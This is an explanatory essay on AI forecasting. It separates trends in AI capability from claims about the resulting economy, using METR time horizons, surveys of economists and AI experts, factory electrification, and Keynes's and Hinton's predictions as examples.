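# Forecasting the direction of AI without claiming to know the world that results

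## What is the difference between forecasting a direction and claiming an outcome?

AI forecasting estimates how artificial intelligence will develop and what effects it will have. Forecasters survey researchers, run prediction markets, extend measured trends and write scenarios, and governments, companies and individuals use the results to plan. Some forecasts concern the AI systems themselves, such as how well they will perform, what they will cost and how much computing power developers will use to train them. Others concern society, such as who will have work, which companies and states will hold power and what people will consider normal. Forecasts about the systems usually rest on better evidence, and forecasters and readers easily place the same confidence in claims about society, where the evidence does not justify it.

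One prediction about 2030 is that AI will do more office tasks than it does today. Another is that AI will have replaced most office workers, two firms will have taken the gains, and the public will have accepted it. People often treat these as short and long versions of the same prediction.

The longer sentence contains three claims about different people. Whether AI replaces most office workers depends on employers, who could instead keep their staff and give them more or different work. Whether two firms take the gains depends on competition. If many companies sell similar systems, prices fall and much of the gain goes to customers. Public acceptance depends on politics, and voters might tolerate the job losses but not the two firms. Any of the three claims can fail while the others hold. Checking them would require employment statistics, company accounts, and polls or election results,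 and an AI system's score on a test of office tasks can't replace any of these.

### The terms

A *directional forecast* is a claim about which way a measurable quantity will move, such as "the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete will keep rising." *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI-testing organisation METR, defines this length exactly. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating each AI system's chance of success to that time. The system's task length is the human time at which its chance of success is 50%. According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and there are hints of a faster pace in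 more recent data.

Even a number this well defined has a wide margin of error. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and it found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. But with a seven-month doubling time, a true figure at the new upper bound would put the trend only about eight months ahead of the estimate. An error of that size changes when a given level is reached but not whether the trend is rising, so a forecaster can be much surer of the direction than of the level.

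An *outcome claim* is a claim about the particular world that results, such as its institutions, winners, jobs or values. An example is "Two firms will take most of the gains from office automation."

A *conditional forecast* gives a probability or estimate for one thing, assuming that another happens, as in "If AI systems keep taking on new office tasks at the recent pace until 2030, there is a 30% chance that they will have replaced most office workers by then." An *unconditional forecast* is an overall estimate that averages over every way the assumptions might turn out, as in "AI will probably not have replaced most office workers by 2030." Readers who see a conditional forecast without its "if" will mistake it for an unconditional one.

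A *scenario* is a coherent account of one possible future, which may or may not have a probability attached. For example, a scenario might describe a laboratory that automates its own research in 2028, keeps the resulting system to itself and bargains with its government over access. Usage varies between fields. The IPCC's *Annex I*, a glossary from the UN's climate panel, says scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a section of an online textbook, treats them as a basis for forecasts, but adds that each such forecast may have a low probability, whereas other methods of expert judgement aim at a likely outcome. A scenario's coherence is not evidence that it will happen under either usage, and scenario planning relies on this when it sets several scenarios side by side.

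### Capability, deployment and societal transformation

Two forecasters can also misunderstand each other because they are thinking of different moments. The RAND report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term Sarma and colleagues mostly use for systems that perform most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. They distinguish three stages.

*Capability* begins when a system that can do a task first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Outsiders may not know, and even the company may be unsure, because tests of narrow tasks are a poor guide to broad ability in real settings. *Deployment* begins when people build the capability into widely used products or ordinary working routines. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects become measurable at scale in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. In bookkeeping,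 capability begins when a laboratory's system closes a month's accounts without help, deployment when thousands of accountancy firms use it every month, and transformation when the national figures for bookkeepers' jobs or output per hour start to change. The forecast "AI will do more office tasks" could refer to capability or deployment, and a careful forecaster would specify which.

Some disputes disappear when forecasts of an AI capability are separated from forecasts of the transformation that follows it. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be correct, because deployment could take the fifteen years in between. They add that computer scientists typically forecast capabilities, while economists typically forecast transformations.

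The researcher and the economist can both be right only if "AGI" refers to what systems can do. Some forecasters use the term "transformative AI" for systems that change the economy or society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Someone who predicts transformative AI by 2030 contradicts the economist. So does a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and expects firms to adopt it within two or three years. Separating the stages shows where people disagree, but it doesn't settle how long each stage lasts.

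Some consequences can come before the last stage. A system that is good at breaking into computer networks can do serious harm while very few people have it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want safety and security measures to track what AI systems can do, whereas labour and education policy can follow observed changes in the economy, because those changes leave more time to react.

The language models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the first draft of this report, and the human authors directed, checked and revised it. The faults they corrected included citations to nonexistent papers, conflated concepts, and claims stated more confidently than their sources supported. This doesn't weaken the distinction between the three stages, because readers can test it by thinking it through. But the report's historical evidence is worth checking against the economic historians'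 own work.

### How long electrification took

Sarma and colleagues cite the electrification of American factories to show how much time can pass between the stages. They put the lag between the first adoption of electricity and productivity gains across manufacturing at two to four decades.

Electricity supplied less than 10% of the power in US manufacturing in 1900 and almost 80% by 1930, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025). *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes a pause of about three decades in which manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to inputs of labour and capital. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Electricity already supplied just over half of factory power in 1919, so deployment was well advanced before productivity growth accelerated.

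David and Wright attribute the delay largely to the design of existing factories. In a steam-powered or water-powered plant, shafts and belts carried power through the building, and machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Many owners at first kept this arrangement and added electric motors, each turning a section of shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth. But this usually required a new factory, and owners had little reason to scrap an old one that still ran.

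Several things outside the factory also had to change. Electricity rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914–1917, partly because political changes let utilities escape regulation by town governments and build regional networks. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade before. A forecaster in 1900 who understood the electric motor perfectly could not have predicted the immigration laws of the 1920s from that knowledge.

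Damron's records of individual factories in North Carolina show that 5% of the state's textile producers used electricity in 1905 and 83% did by 1926. Factories that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Mills that had invested in water power were slower to switch to electricity than steam-powered ones, and partnerships and sole owners were slower than corporations, probably because they found it harder to raise capital. Being near a hydroelectric plant helped, but only within about 30 kilometres.

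The length of the lag depended on location. Sarma and colleagues cite Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, in support of their lag of two to four decades, but in the 2024 revision of that paper, Fiszbein and colleagues argue against the usual account of slow gains. They compare power-intensive industries with industries that needed little power, both in counties near early hydroelectric plants and in counties further away. Near the plants, where power was cheap, the power-intensive industries were pulling ahead in productivity by 1900 and had reorganised their workforces within ten years of electricity's arrival. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared industries across the nation, they found the familiar long lag.

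This bears on whether AI will repeat the pattern. Sarma and colleagues give three reasons why it may not. Companies can distribute software almost instantly through the cloud. Adoption has been quick, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months of its launch. And sufficiently capable systems might speed up their own deployment, for instance by adapting to the organisation that uses them. The first reason is strong if factories were mainly waiting for cheap power, since access to AI doesn't depend on a power line from a nearby dam, but much weaker if they were mainly waiting for new buildings and new ways of working. An accountancy firm can buy access to a model in minutes and still take years to settle who checks the model's work and who is liable for its mistakes. User numbers are weak evidence of that kind of change, and the idea that AI will speed up its own deployment is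 a conjecture about systems more capable than those Sarma and colleagues could observe. They do not specify a lag for AI, and the history gives no good reason to choose one.

The historical evidence on what happened to workers is also unclear. Fiszbein and colleagues found that electricity increased employment where firms were small but not where they were large. They also found that the share of low-skill workers grew while the share of medium-skill workers shrank, whereas Damron's wage data suggest that factories used electricity to replace unskilled labour. The two studies cover different places and use different measures, so both could be right. A century later, economic historians agree on the direction of electrification but are still working out what it did to jobs.

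### From a trend to an outcome

How much does confidence in a trend add to the probability of an outcome? The rule that connects them is a standard one in probability theory:

P(outcome) = P(outcome given trend) × P(trend) + P(outcome given no trend) × P(no trend)

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that AI systems will keep taking on new office tasks at the recent pace until 2030. The outcome she considers is that AI will have replaced most office workers by then. She gives it a 30% chance if the trend holds and a 5% chance if it does not, since some employers might cut staff anyway and accept worse work. These numbers are invented.

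P(outcome) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.27 + 0.005 = 0.275

So she should think the outcome unlikely, at 27.5%, although she is nearly certain of the trend, because the outcome has only a 30% chance even if the trend holds. More evidence for the trend would barely raise her estimate, which would reach only 30% if she became completely certain of the trend.

The trend is still relevant because the outcome is six times as likely with it as without it. If the trend falters, she should lower her estimate considerably. A development can make an outcome much more likely and still leave it improbable.

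A stronger link between the trend and the outcome would make the outcome likely. With her other numbers unchanged, the chance of the outcome given the trend would have to exceed 55% before the outcome became more likely than not; at 80%, the total would be 72.5%. Evidence for such a figure would have to come from employers and governments, such as firms that cut staff after adopting AI and did not hire again, or laws that let a machine sign off work that now needs a qualified person. The chance also depends on the date, since the same trend might make replacement improbable by 2030 and probable by 2050, as the lag in electrification suggests. Experts disagree about this link too. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) trace the experts' disagreement mainly to the effects of highly capable AI, not to the pace of progress.

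Forecasters can overlook the conditional probabilities implied by their own estimates. In *How Not To Predict The Future*, Hickman describes how the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. His catastrophe required such systems, so his estimates implied that if they were built, the chance of catastrophe was just under 8% (0.05 divided by 0.65) and the chance that things would be fine was about 92%. When he saw the figure in that form, he no longer believed it and revised his estimate upwards.

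The result of a forecast can depend on how it is split into steps. Hickman, a professional forecaster, estimated the same risk in two ways. She got 16.1% using Carlsmith's chain of six conditions, and 1.7% using a colleague's breakdown into motive, means and opportunity. The forecaster Eli Lifland also objects that chains like Carlsmith's follow a single route to disaster, and that a model with many routes might give a much higher figure. In the office example, those other routes are covered by the 5% for the outcome without the trend, which is easy to leave out when a forecaster focuses on the trend.

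## How much would knowing the pace of AI progress tell us about the economy?

Two people who disagree about future economic growth may disagree about how fast AI will improve, about what better AI would do to the economy, or about both. Take two invented forecasters, A and B, who both expect the economy to grow by 2% a year unless AI progress is rapid. A thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance and would bring growth of 3%. B thinks it has a 40% chance and would bring growth of 8%. Each overall forecast is an average weighted by those chances:

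A: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 3% = 2.2%

B: 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 8% = 4.4%

The forecasts are 2.2 percentage points apart, and agreeing on the effect would narrow that gap more than agreeing on the probability. If B adopted only A's probability, B's forecast would fall to 3.2% and the gap to 1.0 points. If B kept the 40% probability but adopted A's estimate of the effect, B's forecast would fall to 2.4% and the gap to 0.2 points. If A changed instead, adopting B's probability would leave a gap of 2.0 points, and adopting B's estimate of the effect would leave 1.2.

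So A and B disagree mainly about the economy, and better information about AI would not settle their dispute. It could even push their forecasts further apart. If they knew progress would be rapid, A would forecast 3% and B 8%.

### A survey that separates the two questions

Karger and colleagues asked real forecasters for the same ingredients. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research organisations), 38 superforecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The questions, which also covered policies such as retraining and a basic income, took eight hours on average. About 3% of the experts they invited finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues weighted their answers by experience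 and region.

Each respondent read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030 and estimated how likely a panel of experts would be to pick each one as the best match. The descriptions were long and specific. These are some of their contents, with the economists' average probabilities:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
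| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories with human assistants make rapid improvements | AI finishes years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Robots | Robots load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots do this in any American home as fast as most people | Robots do this in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
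| Economists' probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI systems can do, not how widely people use them, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay their use. AI counted as having an ability only if it could use it as cheaply and reliably as humans. Of the three stages, the scenarios therefore specify only capability. Two economists who disagree about growth in the rapid scenario may disagree about how quickly firms will adopt AI, what happens once they do, or both.

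The AI experts and the economists held similar views about capability. Karger and colleagues report that the AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, and the economists gave them 61%.

### What the economists and AI experts expect

Respondents forecast the US economy overall, taking account of everything they believed about AI, and also under each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

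| | Recent level | Economists, overall | Economists, if rapid | AI experts, overall | AI experts, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Participation, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Participation, 2050 | | 58.3% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |

The economists expect AI to improve a great deal and economic growth to stay about where it is. In their written explanations, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption, with electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Their growth forecast of 2.5% is still higher than most official and commercial forecasts for the same years, which are close to 2%.

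Even the rapid scenario adds only about one percentage point to the economists' forecast of annual growth. Karger and colleagues calculate that this would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050. The economists also expect labor force participation in 2050 to be 4.2 points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, or about 10 million people. No group in the survey expected anything close to the 30% annual growth discussed in some of the literature on advanced AI.

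Economists and AI experts have similar expectations of AI, yet when both groups assume the same rapid progress, their median forecasts for growth in 2045–2049 are 1.8 percentage points apart. This suggests that they disagree about how AI progress would affect growth.

### Splitting up the variance

Medians don't show how individuals differ, so Karger and colleagues also analysed the variance of the forecasts, which measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. They used each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts, the values that the economist thought growth had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below. They fitted a bell curve to these forecasts twice, once for growth overall and once for growth in the rapid scenario.

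An economist's overall forecast should be a weighted mixture of what they expect with rapid progress and what they expect without it. Karger and colleagues could therefore infer what each economist believed about the slow and moderate scenarios combined. They dropped the answers that produced an impossible result.

They then pooled the curves. Imagine picking a scenario at random, using the economists' probabilities, then picking an economist, and then picking a growth rate from that economist's curve for that scenario. After many rounds the growth rates will be widely spread, and a rule of probability theory divides the spread in two:

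total variance = average variance within the scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

Each part divides again, into the uncertainty of individual economists and the disagreement among them. This gives four sources of variance:

| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
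| Disagreement about the economy in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For growth in 2030, 94.9% of the variance lies within the scenarios (the sum of the first two rows, allowing for rounding). Most of that comes from individual economists being unsure what growth will be. Economists disagree far more about the effects of AI at a given level of capability (16.1%) than about capability itself (0.3%). The difference is even larger for participation in 2050.

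The remaining 5.1% of the variance in growth lies between the scenarios. For someone who accepted the economists' pooled view, a perfect forecast of whether AI progress would be rapid would, on average, remove that 5.1%. The standard deviation, which measures spread in the same units as growth, would fall from 1.49 points to about 1.46. For participation in 2050, the same forecast would remove 3.7% of the variance.

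Learning that progress will not be rapid reduces the standard deviation for growth in 2030 to 1.36 points, while learning that it will be rapid increases it to 1.98, a third more than with no news. In the rapid case, the economists would expect higher growth but be less sure how high. Their median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for growth in 2045–2049 are then 1% and 7%. At 7% the economy doubles in about ten years, and at 1% it grows more slowly than it does now. For labor force participation in 2050, the same range runs from 45.5%, far below anything in recent American history, to 61%, close to today's level.

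### The opposite conclusion

Karger and colleagues present this result as a challenge to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). They quote his conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Cunningham thinks forecasters differ mainly about how fast AI capabilities will improve, and less about AI's current effects, the speed of adoption, or how easily AI can replace human work.

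Cunningham collected 14 published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, and they range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The assumptions behind the lowest and highest forecasts support him. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast is the lowest, estimated that AI could help with 20% of tasks in the US economy and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. The highest forecast comes from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI, in which AI takes over most tasks within two decades. An 18-point forecast by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh also assumes full automation within 20 years. Forecasters who assume such different amounts of automation will get different growth rates even if they agree about everything else.

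But some of these assumptions are economic. Whether a firm profits from automating a task depends on wages, prices and the cost of reorganising the work, as well as on what AI can do. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other values from the research literature into Acemoglu's formula and got 0.68 points a year, almost ten times his figure, without assuming a leap in capability. At the other end of the range, GATE gives world growth of 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks. The surveyed economists expect growth of 3.5% in 2045–2049 even if AI can outdo humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. They may expect firms to have automated much less than AI makes possible, but Cunningham counts views about adoption as economics.

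The figure at the top of the range is a conditional forecast, so comparing it with other people's overall forecasts exaggerates how much the forecasters disagree. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not personally expect growth of 30% over the next ten years, partly because the model may be wrong.

Published forecasts can't settle this question, because each author chose a level of AI and a model of the economy together. The survey is a better test because every respondent forecast the economy under the same three scenarios, but it included few people who expect explosive growth. Cunningham may be right about the dispute between those people and everyone else, and Karger and colleagues may be right about the disagreement among economists.

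### How far the result can be trusted

Capability accounts for a small share of the variance mainly because the economists expected rapid progress to add little to growth. They also thought rapid progress unlikely, which reduces its contribution to the total variance, but this matters less. Karger and colleagues' figures imply that average expected growth in 2030 is only about one point higher in the rapid scenario than in the other two. If the economists had given rapid progress a 50% chance, the share of variance between scenarios would have risen from 5% to only about 8%. If they had kept their probabilities but expected an effect of six points, as B does, the share would have been about two-thirds.

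In a worked example, Karger and colleagues' method produces the opposite result. One hypothetical forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth with it and 2.0% without it. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth with it and 2.4% without it. In this example, 89% of the variance lies between the scenarios. Disagreement about capability accounts for 11% of the total variance, and disagreement about effects accounts for about 3%. The survey's result therefore depends on the economists' belief that even very capable AI would change growth only modestly.

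That belief could be wrong, because the survey measures what people think about the economy, and they could all be mistaken in the same direction. Karger and colleagues note that the survey displayed historical data prominently and may have drawn respondents towards it. If rapid progress brought growth of 20%, we could learn a great deal about the economy from the pace of AI progress, whatever the economists had expected. Economists have admitted how little they know about this. In July 2026 Acemoglu signed a public statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who had found many of Acemoglu's projections puzzling. Fortune (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson as saying in the statement, "AI capabilities are advancing far faster than our understanding of the economic implications."

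The analysis also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about effects. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are close, at 2.0% and 2.6%. Even if half the economists had been certain of one scenario and half of the other, that 0.6-point difference would account for only about 4% of the variance.

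A harder problem is that respondents may have read the scenarios differently. One economist might take "rapid" to mean AI that barely fits the description, and another might imagine AI far beyond it. The two would forecast different growth because they have different AI in mind, but in the analysis this would look like a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

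### Tasks and occupations in the 2023 survey

An older survey gives more reason to worry about how people read such questions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which they called full automation of labour, and the combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

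Both questions asked what machines could do, and both included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. On that reading, the two dates should be almost the same, and the 69 years between them come from the way Grace and colleagues asked the questions, not from the time AI will need to spread through the economy. Sarma and colleagues come close to interpreting the gap as that time when they write that the estimate for full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

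Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Respondents may have thought about adoption when they read the word "occupation", despite the instruction not to. This can't easily explain the whole gap, which is much longer than the two to four decades that Sarma and colleagues give for electrification. The gap may also have arisen because only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The order of the questions may have mattered too. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases could have made them more cautious. Some may also have pictured physical work when they read about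 occupations but not tasks.

The survey can't separate these explanations, but the gap is not a fluke, since it was more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Researchers asked for the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities at fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

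So wording could explain most or even all of the 69 years, and the gap does not measure how long AI takes to change the labour market. The dates are also unstable. A similar survey only a year earlier gave 2060 and 2164.

### AI progress since the economists answered

AI has moved quickly relative to Karger and colleagues' scenarios. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the length of software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By late 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In software, AI had roughly reached the slow scenario about four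 years early, although that scenario also requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as a human. The scenarios also cover robots, so if software runs far ahead of robotics, no single scenario will fit well.

The best evidence on whether economists changed their growth forecasts as they came to expect faster AI progress comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group that answers regular surveys. In February 2026 it answered a shorter version of the questions that Karger and colleagues had asked. Its 54 economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the original survey. Yet their median forecast for growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5%, the same as before, and their forecast for the rapid scenario was 3.0%, slightly below the original 3.3%. These were different people, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But it fits the earlier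 analysis, because if rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 10% to 20% should add only about 0.1 percentage points to the overall forecast.

The panel forecast growth again in June and July 2026, this time for advanced economies as a group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected growth of 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. In February the panel's experts had given the same figure for the United States alone. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more if progress is rapid.

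## When past forecasters got the trend right, did they get the resulting world right?

Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet, but some older ones can. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes correctly predicted how rich people would become, but he was mostly wrong about how little they would work. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton correctly predicted that AI would get better at reading medical scans, but he also said that people should stop training radiologists, and there is now a shortage of them. Telephone operators, however, did lose their jobs to automatic switches.

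### What Keynes forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes made three forecasts, about income, work and attitudes to money.

Keynes predicted that within a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. That requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1% a year, and he based it on the growth of capital and of technical efficiency, which he thought was improving by more than 1% a year. He was right. Output per person in Britain in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level (Crafts 2021, *The 15-Hour Week*). Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, found the United States on course for eight times, and Avenir Suisse's *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock* puts Swiss income at about six times its 1930 level.

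Keynes also concluded that humanity might solve its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. A world war began nine years later and the world's population has roughly quadrupled, yet incomes still grew as he expected.

Keynes's claim about work was more tentative than its reputation suggests. He thought that people whose needs were met would still want some work to be contented, and that a fifteen-hour week "may put off the problem" of how to fill their time. Such a short week depends on people preferring leisure to more goods and sharing out the remaining work, neither of which follows from a growth rate.

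A fifteen-hour week is 780 hours a year. British men worked about 2,500 hours in 1931. JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from a Japanese labour research institute, gives the OECD's recent figures:

| Hours per worker | 1995 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,886 | 1,796 | −5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,586 | 1,512 | −5% |
| Germany | 1,529 | 1,331 | −13% |
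| Japan | 1,884 | 1,617 | −14% |

The OECD compiles these figures to follow each country over time, so they are less reliable for comparing countries. They also aren't comparable with the hours of British men in 1931, because they include women and part-time workers. But even the German figure is 1.7 times the hours Keynes had in mind.

He also went well beyond the trend. Friedman reports that the American full-time week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. Another century at the same proportional rate would have brought it to about 32 hours. The decline continued at nearly that rate until 1970, when the average was just under 39 hours, and then stopped. In 2012 the average was 38.5 hours, the same as in 1980.

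Crafts finds a larger gain in leisure when he measures it over a lifetime instead of a week. A fifteen-hour week would have given British men 52% more waking time outside paid work than they had in 1931, but by 2011 their weekly gain was only 20%. Over a lifetime, a 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect 58% more hours of leisure and housework than one in 1931. More than two-thirds of the extra hours come in retirement, which has lengthened mainly because people live longer. Crafts argues that this lifetime gain is bigger than Keynes would have predicted.

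The extra leisure is real, but it is a weak defence of the forecast because almost any forecast looks better if its defenders can choose the measure afterwards. Keynes did not discuss retirement, so Crafts had to guess what Keynes would have assumed about it.

Keynes's third forecast was that people would come to consider the love of money as a possession "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". He added that avarice would remain useful for at least another hundred years, so the change is not due before 2030. The evidence so far can only show whether attitudes are moving in the direction he predicted.

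In the United States they seem to have moved the other way. Demo Memo (2019) reports that the share of first-year college students who called being "very well off financially" a very important or essential goal rose from 42% in 1966 to 82.5% in 2017. The share who said the same about developing a philosophy of life fell from 86% to 48%. *Understanding the Entering Class of 2025* (Soler, Stolzenberg and Napier, 2026) reports that 72% of the students surveyed called making more money a very important reason to attend college, though that is a different question and the sample was not nationally representative.

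These surveys measure Keynes's claim poorly. Conversable Economist's *What Are the Objectives of First-Year College Students?* (2024) points out that college has become far more expensive and now attracts more people with economic goals. Women's answers also changed the average, since only 32% of women named wealth as a priority in 1966, compared with 54% of men. And a student who wants money for a house or a family does not love it "as a possession", which Keynes explicitly distinguished from loving it as a means to enjoy life.

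### Why hours did not follow income

People could have worked Keynes's fifteen-hour week without becoming poorer than they were in 1930. Even if output per hour had risen only fivefold since then, fifteen hours of work would now produce about 60% more than 47 hours did in 1930. Most people have instead worked more than fifteen hours a week and consumed more.

A pay rise encourages people to work less, because they can afford more time off, but also to work more, because they lose more pay for each hour they take off. Economists can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Keynes implicitly assumed that the first would be much larger.

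Keynes also underestimated how much more people would want. He distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what their neighbours have from needs to feel superior to others. He admitted that the second kind might be insatiable, but expected the first to matter more. Friedman adds that some luxuries turn into necessities. A telephone was optional when few households had one, but doing without one today cuts a person off from everyone else. Cars became necessary in the same way once builders laid out cities for drivers.

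Friedman's main explanation is inequality. He argues that Keynes was roughly right about the growth of average output but wrong about who would receive the gains. The median American family's income grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3% a year after that, and the working week stopped shrinking at about the same time. At the average rate for 1947–2012, median income would be about three and a half times as high after a century, which is below Keynes's lowest figure.

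The timing supports Friedman's view that inequality is the explanation. Work also became more pleasant as people left farms and heavy labour for offices, but that shift began long before the 1970s, so it can't easily explain why working hours suddenly stopped falling. The OECD figures suggest, however, that inequality isn't the whole explanation. Friedman says that it has widened in practically all the advanced economies, yet hours in Germany and Japan have kept falling, though some of that fall may come from more part-time work.

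Crafts offers a further reason that fits his lifetime figures. People who expect a long retirement have to save for it, which is hard to do on fifteen hours of work a week. Keynes could not have learned any of this from the growth rate and would have needed separate forecasts of inequality, consumer habits and how long people live after 65.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made his remark at a machine-learning conference in Toronto. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, although "it might be 10". He said people should stop training radiologists at once. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton also compared a working radiologist to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and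 hasn't yet looked down.

In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans separates Hinton's prediction about a task from his advice. The advice also depended on hospitals wanting far fewer radiologists once a machine could do that task.

The prediction has held up better than the advice, but "better than radiologists" is too vague to score, because a system could beat them at screening mammograms and do worse on a rare bone disease. AI does help with the work. At the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, one tool saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Another tool, from Rad AI, drafts the conclusions of reports and saves close to an hour per shift, according to the company's co-founder.

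The profession has grown in the meantime. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has risen by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026, 7,469 vacancies were advertised, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The average salary in 2025 was $571,000, up 9% in a year. The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

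One reason is that radiologists do more than read images. They advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, argues that when AI speeds up one task, doctors spend more time on the others.

Rules also keep a person in the process. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. It is also unclear who would be liable if an AI system working alone missed a tumour.

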